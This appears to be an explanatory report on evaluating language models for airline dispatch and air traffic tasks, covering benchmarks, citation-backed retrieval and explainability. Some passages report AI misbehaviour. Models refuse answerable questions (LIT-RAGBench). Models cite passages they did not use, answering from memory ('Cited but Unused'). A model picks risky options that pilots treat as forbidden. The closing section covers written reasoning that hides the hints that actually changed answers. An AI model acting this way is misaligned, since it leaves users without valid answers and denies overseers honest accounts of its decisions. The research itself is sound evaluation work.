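In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes gave models 300 multiple-choice questions, with four or five options each and no documents to consult. Half of the questions concern ground operations at airports, and most of the others concern international rules and US regulations. In the results of 29 June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 44 models, at 82.7%. GPT-5 scored 80.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 79.0%. The comparison figure for human experts is about 95%.

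That informal figure comes from a small number of aviation professionals who stopped at a conference stand and answered some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. The models' scores are also imprecise, because each comes from a single run. GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so its lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. Guessing also raises scores. A model that could reliably answer 77% of the questions and picked at random from four options on the rest would score about 83%.

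Some of the models' apparent mistakes came from errors in the answer key. On two questions, almost every model was marked wrong for choosing the same option, which fitted the regulations better than the official answer. One question was about the definition of operational control, and the other was about who must brief the captain on weather and faulty facilities (the dispatcher). Brooker and Hughes corrected both and suspect more errors among the questions on US regulations, which models failed 53% of the time on average, compared with about 23% for ground operations and for international rules.

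A question about traffic cones probably reveals more about how models fail. The manual it was based on requires a cone under the tail of an arriving aircraft and leaves the other cones to industry recommendations or the airline. Nearly every model relied on broad knowledge and chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice but not the manual's requirement. An airline's own procedures can differ from common practice in the same way, so a model needs them in its context.

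*Pre-Flight* covers no safety-critical functions, and Brooker and Hughes warn against taking a high score to mean that a model is fit for use. Its multiple-choice format also makes omissions less likely, because the right answer is always among the options. In the dispatch case, the model has no list of options that mentions the NOTAM.

Brooker and Hughes add that models often express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, citing research from 2024. Their test doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether newer models have the same fault. A model's confidence matches its accuracy if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But even a model that met this standard for every statement could mislead a dispatcher. Its high confidence could be justified when it states that the published runway length is 2,800 m, that the aircraft needs 2,450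 m and that the second number is smaller. To give a useful warning, it would have to estimate separately how likely it is to have overlooked something.

### Scoring errors by their consequences

Air traffic controllers give short instructions over the radio, and pilots read them back so that the controller can catch any mistake. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information in an instruction, then turned the ratings into weights. Callsigns, runways and altitudes got 1, headings 0.8, conditions such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5, radio frequencies 0.4 and the name of the controller's unit 0.2.

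Eight models then extracted the actions and details from 500 real instructions, which five controllers had labelled by hand. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-plus, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers scored each action in two ways. If w is the weight of a detail and m is 1 when the model gets that detail right and 0 when it doesn't, then

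linear score = sum of (w × m) / sum of w

geometric score = exp( sum of (w × ln(m + 0.00001)) / sum of w ).

The 0.00001 is there because zero has no logarithm. In the geometric score, a correct detail adds almost nothing to the upper sum, while a wrong one adds a large negative number. If wrong details carry a share s of the total weight, the linear score is 1 − s and the geometric score is about 0.00001 to the power s.

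In one of the paper's examples, a controller clears an aircraft to descend to flight level 240 (about 24,000 feet) and the model records 250. The linear score is 0.68, which means the altitude carries 32% of the weight. The geometric score is 0.00001 to the power 0.32, or roughly 0.02. The model gets about two thirds of the credit under the linear score, even though the aircraft would level off 1,000 feet too high, where there may be other traffic.

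| Error in the extracted instruction | Linear score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit to contact ("tower" for "ground") | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Radio frequency missing | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Wrong altitude | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Heading missing | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The exact scores depend on the weights and the small constant chosen. If all ten facts in the dispatch case had equal weight, an answer without the NOTAM would score 0.90 on the linear measure and 0.32 on the geometric one. It would score much lower if the NOTAM had a larger weight. Chang and colleagues report that changing the constant did not affect the models' scores or ranking, but with a constant of 0.001 the wrong altitude would score 0.11.

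A geometric score is also practically never higher than the linear score with the same weights, so a drop from the linear to the geometric score is no evidence against a model. Controllers' ratings of how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were are better evidence for using the geometric score. Those ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with ordinary F1.

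Without special instructions or training, GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 0.74 on F1, 0.77 on the linear score and 0.54 on the geometric score. It got 44.2% of the instructions completely right, compared with 8.0% for Qwen3-8B. These shares somewhat understate performance, because the comparison also penalises a model for dividing a phrase in the wrong place. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of 93 instructions with a numerical heading, though often as part of a longer phrase that the strict comparison rejected.

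Across the eight models, 61% of the actions with a geometric score below 0.1 were missing just one detail. Half of all actions below that score lacked a condition. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who acts on the first may climb too early. The hours in the dispatch case's NOTAM are the same kind of condition.

The second part of the study tested whether models recognise danger. The researchers made up 1,000 readbacks, 300 of them correct and 700 with a deliberate error, and asked models to rate each as correct, high risk, critical or extreme. They did not include GPT-5.4 in this part. They also tested three small models after risk-aware fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, with mistakes on severe cases counting more.

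| Model | Danger understated | Right risk level | Danger understated after fine-tuning | Right risk level after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 48.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 38.2% | 8.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.0% | 64.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen-plus | 4.9% | 53.0% | not tested | not tested |
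| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 24.4% | 8.0% | 93.6% |

These percentages are all shares of the full 1,000 readbacks, but a model can understate the danger only when the readback is faulty. Among the 700 faulty readbacks, GPT-4o-mini understated the danger in 66% and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in 12%.

Llama-3.1-8B understated danger more often after fine-tuning, although its ratings became far more accurate. Before fine-tuning, it overstated the danger or gave no usable answer in 72.5% of cases. A model that rates nearly everything as dangerous will rarely understate a danger, but controllers could not use its warnings. Operators therefore need to see the rates of both missed dangers and false alarms.

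Adding a written explanation of the rules and some worked examples to the instructions also helped. The share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini understated danger fell from 45.9% to 4.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 10.0% to 5.7%. The cases contain equal numbers of ten types of readback, so these rates don't predict how often a model would fail on a real radio frequency.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), the group's earlier paper, tested models on 1,000 radio transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The choice of score could change which model came first. Gemini 3 Flash had the best consequence-weighted score, 0.69, but got the action and every critical detail right in only 25% of transmissions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.68 and got 42% fully right. The strongest models often recognised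 more than 94% of callsigns, whereas Qwen-plus and Qwen3-14B recognised fewer than 20% of runways. These results came from clean written transcripts. When a speech-recognition program supplied the text instead, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.45 to 0.07.

### Notices, radio dialogue and flight paths

Reading NOTAMs is closer to the dispatcher's work. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) had models turn 10,000 notices into structured data and counted an answer as correct only if every field matched the experts' version. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 82.8% over four kinds of notice and GPT-4o 78.5%. On runway notices they scored 79.2% and 77.0%, so each made an error in more than a fifth of them. Conventional pattern-matching rules scored 44.3% on the same notices. A small model the researchers trained for the task scored higher than both large models, at 83.6%.

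The researchers give an example of an omission that a reader could easily miss. A notice closed Choiseul Bay airport in Solomon Islands to all operations. Typical systems recorded that the airport was closed but did not list its runway, which the notice does not mention. A program that later looked up the runway would find no closure.

The runway task also leaves out the remaining runway length, which the dispatch case depends on. The model must treat a partial closure as a full closure, and its output has no field for the length still open. A model could therefore score 100% without recording that 400 m of runway were unavailable. Treating the whole runway as closed is the cautious choice, but it would stop many flights that have enough room.

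Scores also vary by subject. In Liu and colleagues' *Knots* tests, the best F1 scores were 96% for landing aids, 84% for runways and taxiways and 77% for airspace restrictions, all achieved by Gemini 2.5 Flash with five worked examples. The landing-aid score alone would overstate how well the model reads notices about runways. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

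In radio dialogue, models imitated a controller's style better than they gave operationally correct replies. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* tested nine models on the recorded conversation from one light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six older open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. A judge model, GPT-5.5, rated their replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for callsigns and for brevity, but 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best overall, scored 2.86 for correctness.

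The judge was stricter than a human expert, who rated 180 of the same replies and gave an average of 3.79 for correctness where the judge had given 2.89. The expert could see the judge's ratings, so the two sets were not independent, but correctness scored lowest in both. The test also put the models at a disadvantage because they had no radar picture or live weather, and a human controller would do badly without them too.

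In one of the failures in this experiment, the model said nothing false but left out essential information. Under the longest and strictest set of instructions, models increasingly answered just "Roger". One model gave that answer for the third time in a row when the pilot needed to hear that radar service was ending and which frequency to call next.

Conventional forecasting software was still better than language models at the numerical task of predicting an aircraft's movements. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 language models data from 708 flight segments and asked for the aircraft's next position and attitude. In a closer comparison, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B had average errors between 11 and 14, depending on their instructions, against 7.01 for a specialised forecaster. The error measure combines different quantities and has no unit. The language models did worst during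 climb and approach, when height, speed and the aircraft's configuration change together. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B are both older models.

The same test also shows how a combined score can reward form. GLM-4-9B-Chat filled in every field in the right format, but only 0.7% of its values were valid. It still scored 70 out of 100 for following instructions because completeness and format made up 70% of that score.

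### How models compare with trained staff

In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave six scenarios to 36 professional pilots, 36 non-pilots and Phi-3-Mini-Instruct, a small model that they ran on their own computer. Three scenarios were about operations: whether to switch off the weather radar, whether to continue at the risk of a serious failure, and whether to stay on course through a storm. No pilot chose the risky option in any of these three. Between 22% and 47% of the non-pilots did, and the model did every time.

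In a fourth scenario, a rescuer has 20 people safely aboard and can try to save 30 more, with a 50% chance of losing everyone. Trying would save 25 people on average, five more than returning. The model chose to try, while all the pilots chose to return with the 20. De Morais and colleagues suggest that pilots treat certain hazards as forbidden, while the model weighs them as probabilities.

This explanation is plausible, but results from one small model can't establish it for language models in general. Phi-3-Mini-Instruct is far weaker than the models an airline would consider in late 2026, and the researchers had trained it further. The pilots were also answering a questionnaire, without the pressure of an alarm or low fuel. The study does suggest a useful test of whether stronger models recommend actions that an operator's rules forbid when the expected result looks good.

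People make mistakes too, as the Melbourne crews did, so a common objection to these results is that perfection is an unreasonable standard. Comparing models with people requires a human error rate, which the two incidents can't provide without the number of crews who used the shortened runway correctly. The studies of models also give little evidence of how often people err. In Chang and colleagues' project, the five controllers agreed with one another at 0.84, where 1 is perfect, on exactly which words belonged to each detail, so some of the models' shortfall may reflect disagreements that experts have too. However, controllers who divide a sentence differently may still understand it in the same way, and those in the project weren't handling traffic at the time.

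The other objection is that models improve quickly, so results from older ones soon lose their value. The best score on *Pre-Flight* rose from about 75% in early 2025 to 82.7% in mid-2026, which cut errors by nearly a third. Three of the top four models in Epoch AI's *Models*, a ranking by general capability that runs to September 2026, are newer than the *Pre-Flight* results. These newer models probably also make fewer mistakes on aviation tasks.

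This objection is a good reason not to treat any percentage in these studies as a limit on what models can do. The objection doesn't establish how often the model an operator wants to use will miss a shortened runway. A better model is more likely to use a notice it receives, but someone still has to measure how much more likely.

A fair comparison would give trained dispatchers and the model the same flights, with the complete set of notices, the same manuals and a realistic time limit. Some flights would have a notice that changes the decision, and others would be identical except that the notice had been cancelled. The main result would be the share of critical notices that the dispatchers and the model each missed, with wrong refusals counted separately. Trained dispatchers should rarely miss a critical notice, so the test would need many flights.

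The test should also be fair to both sides. Dispatchers get tired and are interrupted, so some of the test should take place late in a real shift. They can also phone an airport about a notice they don't understand, so the model should be able to ask for help too. It should get credit for stopping when it has good reason to doubt its answer.

The test should include dispatchers working with the model, since that is how an airline would use it. Suppose that dispatchers miss 2% of critical notices and the model misses 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated and each checked every notice independently, both would miss only one critical notice in a thousand. If the model missed every notice that the dispatchers missed, adding it would leave the rate at 2%. Researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from the two error rates alone, so they would have to record which notices each side missed.

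## Source traceability: linking each answer to the rule behind it

When a dispatcher disagrees with a model's answer about a flight, someone has to use the documents to determine who is right. That requires source traceability, a checkable link from each statement in the answer to the passage in the current approved document that supports it.

A model that answers from its weights alone can't link its answer to the rule behind it. Training spreads the influence of each text over a huge number of weights and keeps no record of which page the model learned from, for example, that a deferred item adds 150 m. If a dispatcher asks for the source, the model generates one in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the page it names may contain a different rule or may not exist.

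The weights also go out of date. If an airline revises a manual after training, the weights contain nothing from the new edition, and the old one may still influence answers with no sign that it has been withdrawn. Further training could add the new edition, but *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) lists several drawbacks: the model may forget other things, it may invent more when old and new information conflict, and the change is hard to undo. Replacing a file in a document collection is quick, and the airline can restore the old file if the new one is faulty.

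### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages from a chosen collection of documents outside the model and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. Immordino and colleagues built such an assistant for questions about EASA's drone rules, mainly the method for assessing the risk of an operation.

Linking answers to rules starts with splitting the documents into passages. Many systems cut at a fixed length, which can leave a rule in one passage and its exception in the next. Immordino and colleagues split theirs by hand into one passage per article or piece of guidance. They left out figures and had ChatGPT 5.2 rewrite each table as continuous text. That makes tables searchable, but the answering model then reads a paraphrase instead of the original, and any error in it carries over into the answers. An airline would run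 into this problem early, because equipment lists and performance data are mostly tables.

Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*, also split documents by entry. Their planned database records each entry's date, page and cross-references, and whether a person has verified it. They have not yet published measurements of how well it works.

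Next comes indexing. A small neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The question goes through the same network. If q is the question's vector and v a passage's, then

similarity = (q · v) / (length of q × length of v).

A search by meaning represents the question and each passage as vectors and scores how similar they are. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. This search can match a question about a shortened runway with a passage about "reduced declared distances". A second search looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight, which suits codes such as "09L".

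The assistant merges the two ranked lists by scoring each passage, adding 1 / (60 + rank) for every list it appears in. A passage that comes tenth in both lists scores about 0.029, while one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores about 0.016. Favoring passages that appear in both lists is usually sensible, but it could push down a tersely coded notice that only the word search finds.

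A slower model then re-ranks the best ten passages by comparing the question with each one token by token. Finally, the language model receives the question, up to about 12,000 characters of passages with their identifiers, and instructions to answer only from those passages, cite them and state what is missing. The language model generates the citations as text, so they can be wrong like any other part of the answer.

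In the assistant's retrieval test, the first ten results included the right passage for 91.7% of the questions. The rate was 100% for questions that used the rule's own terms and 75% for those the researchers had thoroughly reworded. Immordino and colleagues describe 15 questions, but their percentages fit 12. In a test that small, one more miss would have lowered the overall result by about eight points.

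Finding the passage did not ensure a supported answer. The passages and citations fully supported only half of the answers when questions used the rule's own terms, and only a quarter when questions used synonyms. These figures are also rough, because the published categories don't add up to 100%.

In a second task, the assistant rated five drone operations on four points, ten times each. The ratings agreed across runs 91.7% of the time on average, and the majority rating was right 81.8% of the time. The hardest point was the approval route an operation should take, on which the ratings were 83.3% consistent but only 66.6% right. The answering model was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and a stronger one would probably do better with the same passages.

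### What a knowledge graph adds

Ordinary retrieval scores each passage separately, so it may find a rule but miss an exception in a later chapter. A knowledge graph stores documents, rules and things as points joined by labelled links. In the dispatch case, one link could join the deferred item to its 150 m penalty and another to the conditions under which the deferral is not allowed. Once software has found the item, it can follow both links, even if those conditions share no words with the question.

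Several groups have built such graphs from regulations. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) joins articles from 12 Korean regulations with links for "part of", "references" and "delegates to". *ViHERMES* (2026), which covers Vietnamese healthcare rules, adds "amends" and "replaces". When a rule refers to a document missing from the collection, the system creates a placeholder for it. An airline could use these placeholders to warn dispatchers that part of a rule is missing.

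A graph helps only if it contains the right links. In *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a system for financial regulation, 68% of the missed links came from references that name no article, such as "consistent with the provisions governing capital requirements". New provisions don't affect the graph's rankings until the next full rebuild has checked their links. That delay is acceptable for rules that banks usually have more than 30 days to implement, but a NOTAM may take effect within hours.

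The aviation safety graph in *Building Trust in the Skies* draws on 68,681 US accident records from 1990 to November 2025 and contains 205,922 entities and 137,241 relationships. A language model, Llama-3, translates the user's question into a database query, and the answer uses the records that the query returns. The graph can therefore link a statement to an accident record, but it contains no operating rules for deciding whether a flight may depart.

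The paper claims better accuracy and traceability than a language model alone but gives no accuracy scores. One of its examples shows how the last step can fail. A user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles. The query filtered by manufacturer and airport and returned two records, but it left those two columns out of the results. The model replied that the data did not mention Boeing or Los Angeles and that it could not answer.

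*Building Trust in the Skies* also says that models adapted to a technical field hallucinate, or invent content, at a rate of 15% to 25%. It attributes the figure to a 2024 article by Miller and Zhao in *Safety Science*. A search for the article's title did not find it, so the figure needs another source before anyone relies on it. The paper also cites two standards as requiring traceability. The first, DO-178C, applies traceability to requirements, not to the sources of an answer. The second, "ISO/IEC/IEEE 8800", appears to be a mistake for ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

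### How a cited answer can still be wrong

In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) had small models write accident scenarios for safety analysts, based on NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports. Each scenario links to the most similar reports in a set that the researchers had kept out of the prompts and the fine-tuning. The links therefore show that something similar has happened before, but they don't identify the scenario's source. In the set-up the researchers chose, a scenario and its closest report shared on average 46% of all the factors found in either, such as weather or flight phase.

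That may be enough for analysts looking for hazards they haven't considered, but a dispatcher has no use for a similar NOTAM from another night. The same study found that 13% of the scenarios were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome. None were invalid once a separate algorithm supplied the list of factors and the model wrote only the story.

**The passage does not support the claim.** Suppose an answer states that 2,800 m of runway is available at 22:30 tonight and cites the airport's published data. The cited page gives the 2,800 m figure but has no information about tonight.

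Such mismatches are common. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and had another model compare each claim with the cited page. In 30.6% of cases, the claim distorted the page or had no basis in it, and the rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. The study also found that 27.1% of the citations led to an unsuitable source, such as a personal blog on a medical question. An airline can avoid unsuitable sources by searching only approved documents, but it can still get distorted claims.

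Results from medicine and biology are no better. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. With a second judge model, the last figure was 10.6%. In SourceCheckup, a 2025 test summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources.

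*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to what an airline would build. The researchers gave 14 models 222 questions, along with sections of four clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked that the quoted words occurred in the guideline, and a judge model decided whether they supported the whole claim. The researchers then searched the same sections for better quotations. The table shows results as shares of all the claims each model made.

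| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's low score is therefore weak evidence about whether its claims were true. The guidelines supported most of them, but its quotations left out part of that support. In the dispatch case, the equivalent would be claiming that the deferred item adds 150 m and needs repair within ten days, but quoting only the text about the 150 m. The dispatcher would have to open the equipment list to check the deadline, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

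A model can cite a passage that it did not use to produce its claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model actually used the source to produce it. They traced the calculations inside Llama-3.1-8B and found that its decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name occurring in the question and the document. This decision process was partly separate from the one that produced the answer.

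A right answer with a right source is enough for a dispatcher on a single flight, but how the model arrived at them matters when the rule changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where answers came from by replacing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asking again. An answer that kept the old value came from the model's weights. Across six small models, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could decide. For the four largest of these models, 89% to 100% of such answers still carried a citation, although the passages now gave a different value.

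The models ignored a passage more often when its value was further from the original. Qwen2.5-14B ignored the passage 8.5% of the time when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% of the time when it was more than a century off. A NOTAM also contradicts what a model may have learned, such as a runway's usual length, so the conflict tested in the experiment also occurs in real operations.

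The standard automatic check, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, did no better than chance at picking out answers that came from the model's weights. Searching the cited passage for the answer's value would have worked better. For Qwen2.5-7B, that search would have caught all 35 answers where the model had ignored the passages, and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the cited answers where it had followed them. An airline can also run the experiment itself by changing 400 m to 300 m in a test copy of the NOTAM. 2,500 m would then remain, so the answer should change to yes.

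**The cited revision is superseded.** Suppose the previous edition of the equipment list added only 50 m for the deferred item. Under that edition, the aircraft needs 2,350 m and has 2,400 m, so the answer would be that the flight can go, supported by an accurate quotation from a genuine page.

Search by meaning is poorly suited to telling versions of a rule apart. If an amendment changes a deadline from 30 to 60 days, both versions are almost equally similar to the question, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Even when the search finds the right version, similar text from other versions can mislead the model, which *VersionRAG* (2025) illustrates with software manuals. *VersionRAG*'s method records how versions relate to one another, and it answered 90% of a set of questions about versions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

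A superseding document can also look nothing like the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question closely, while the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. Bacellar counted a search as successful if it led to the right answer without ignoring a superseding document. Ordinary search succeeded on 27% of questions about security flaws, 17% about overruled court decisions and 6% about drug records. A two-stage method, which finds a relevant document and then looks for anything that supersedes it, succeeded on 98%, 93% and 77%, respectively.

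Another remedy is to exclude documents that don't apply before the search ranks anything. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this by version, place, date and type of applicant. On 200 questions about Chinese administrative documents, drawn from a collection of about 73,000, it scored 97.7 out of 100. Google's Gemini File Search, without added version rules, scored 88.1. Wang and colleagues work for the company that sells the first system. The two systems also use different models and indexes, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

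Seven of the Google service's answers were wrong even though they cited an average of 13 documents each. One answer gave a Shenzhen district's talent allowance for doctoral graduates of top universities as 80,000 yuan, but the rule sets it at 200,000. Filters can also cause errors, because a wrong date on the correct document removes it from the search. Wang and colleagues' system therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in their labels is high.

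**An exception is missing.** Suppose the airline unloads some cargo, so the aircraft needs 2,350 m of runway, including the 150 m penalty. With 2,400 m available, the flight appears to be allowed. But a note elsewhere in the equipment list forbids this deferral on any runway shorter than 2,500 m. If the search misses that note, the conclusion will be wrong even if every statement in the answer has a correct, current citation.

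**Two sources conflict.** Suppose a second NOTAM for the same night withdraws 300 m, without cancelling the one that withdraws 400 m. The second notice allows the flight, but the first still forbids it. A model that cites only the second will answer yes and have a source to support it. Some search methods make this more likely. To save space, Immordino and colleagues' assistant ranks passages lower if they closely resemble one it has already chosen, as two notices that differ in a single number would. A link labelled "replaces" would resolve the conflict if the airport had issued the second notice as a replacement, but otherwise someone has to call the airport.

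### Refusing when the evidence is insufficient

If the passages don't settle the question, the system should decline to answer and state what is missing. *SURE-RAG* (2026) points out that a relevant passage may not be sufficient. It classes evidence as insufficient when part of it is missing, when it covers the topic but not the point at issue, or when a conflict remains unresolved. The airport's page about the right runway is relevant to the 22:30 departure, but it can't show that no notice applies.

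Models often answer even when the retrieved passages don't support an answer. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) attributes this to training in which every example has an answer, so models are never penalized for answering without support. In that study, training a model on several versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting and irrelevant passages, taught it to refuse when the search had failed, without significantly reducing its accuracy on the questions it could answer. Judging whether partly relevant passages are enough remains unsolved. Training models to reason at length doesn't reliably help them abstain, according to AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 test sets cited in *HopRefusalBench* (2026).

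*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested how often a system refuses to answer when the supporting passages are missing, using 400 questions from each of three test sets. When the system searched by both words and meaning, it refused 76.7% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.8% of the time. When the model instead searched by explicit combinations of words, refusals rose to 82.8% and wrong answers fell to 8.3%. The remaining answers were correct even without the passages. The improvement is likely because a word search can return nothing, whereas a search by meaning always returns something that looks related.

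*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse to answer even when the passages are sufficient, and that this tendency was strongest in Claude. Suppose dispatchers ask 1,000 questions and the documents can't answer 100 of them. At the better rates above, the system refuses 83 of the 100 and answers 8 wrongly. If it also refuses 5% of the other 900, dispatchers have to look up 45 answers that were in the documents. A stricter setting would reduce the number of wrong answers but add to these lookups, so the airline has to decide how many extra lookups it will accept to prevent one wrong answer.

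Wang and colleagues' system tests whether the passages that passed the filters are sufficient before the model writes an answer, rather than leaving that decision to the model. On 13 questions that the documents answered only in part, it got full credit for 11, compared with 6 for the Google service. All 200 questions had a source document, so the comparison doesn't show how well either system refuses when the collection contains nothing relevant.

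### What a citation proves

A citation alone proves only that the model generated a reference. If a program has also checked the quotation and edition, the citation proves that a document now in force contains those words. Someone still has to read them and judge whether they support the statement, which takes a few seconds if the citation points to one sentence and much longer if it links to a 300-page manual.

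Missing notices and exceptions need a different check, because no citation points to them. The system could list every notice in force at the airport at 22:30, including those the answer doesn't use. If the notice about the shortened runway were among the unused ones, the dispatcher could spot the omission without searching for it. The list may be incomplete, but NOTAMs carry serial numbers, so ordinary software can check the list against the official feed before anyone relies on the answer.

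## The black box: whether a model can explain its own answer

A model might answer the dispatch case with "No. The aircraft needs 2,450 m of runway and only 2,400 m remain." Both figures are correct, and the dispatcher could confirm them through links to the NOTAM and the equipment list. The shortfall is a good reason to keep the aircraft on the ground, but the model may have answered "No" for a different reason, perhaps because the prompt contained an unusually long list of notices.

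A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot interpret as reasons for the output. (In aviation, the term also means a flight recorder.) A rules engine is not a black box to anyone who has its code, because they can find the line that produced a refusal and read the reason there.

### What disclosure would cure

The company that trained a model may keep its weights secret, but publishing them, or showing them to a regulator in confidence, would not make the model's answers understandable. Anyone can download the 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Generating one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 16 billion operations, and none of them is labelled with a meaning such as "runway too short". An engineer could print the whole calculation behind a "No" and still be unable to tell whether the NOTAM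 had affected the answer.

Besides the model's weights, a hosted service can hide which version of the model replied, which settings applied, and what instructions the provider added before the question. The model's reasoning may be missing too. By default, the interface described in Google's *Gemini thinking* returns only the final output, although developers can switch on summaries of the reasoning. Google Cloud warns that even then, some requests may return no reasoning. The provider could disclose most of this information, and the operator would have to keep it in its own logs.

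| What makes the model opaque | Would disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights secret | It would end the secrecy, but the weights would still be unreadable |
| The weights are public, but nobody can read them as reasons | No, because there is nothing left to disclose |
| The service hides its version, settings or working | Yes, for the version and settings; the full working would show only what the model wrote |

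If a model misses a shortened runway, an airline can establish exactly which model made the mistake when the vendor has disclosed the model's weights, version number and settings. But even with all of that information, the airline can't look up why the model made it.

### Explanations for dispatchers and for investigators

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to tell people how an AI application produces its results. The information has to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. The right detail and timing depend on who is asking, so the paper distinguishes two kinds of explainability.

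Operational explainability is for the people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They need to understand its recommendations, anticipate how it will behave and judge how far to trust it. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and safety investigators. They need far more detail, including which inputs cause which outputs, where the model stops working properly and whether its training data biased it.

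At 22:10, the dispatcher needs one line saying that the flight is 50 m short of runway because of tonight's NOTAM. Suppose instead that the model had wrongly answered yes and the aircraft had run off the end of the runway. An investigator would want to know whether the notice reached the model, whether the model confused it with another runway's notice, and which other notices it would have missed in the same way. Those answers may take months to find, and they would not help a dispatcher with twenty minutes left.

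A single explanation can't easily serve both purposes. It may also serve the first poorly without anyone noticing, because a dispatcher can't quickly tell a reliable account of how the model reached its answer from one that merely fits the documents.

EASA asks developers to open the black box only "as much as practicable". Its Issue 02 is guidance that prepares for later rules, and it leaves large language models to a later issue. EASA (2026) has since published a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new draft keeps both kinds of explainability and covers language models. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA still described Issue 03 as proposed.

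### Whether the written reasoning is the reason

The obvious candidate for an explanation is the working that current models write before they answer. It is a better candidate than an explanation the dispatcher requests afterwards, which is new text and may not match the earlier calculation. The working is in the context when the model produces its answer, so it can influence the result. But the notices are in the context too, and the model may base its answer on them without using the working.

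Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this by giving two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail was not evidence of faithfulness.

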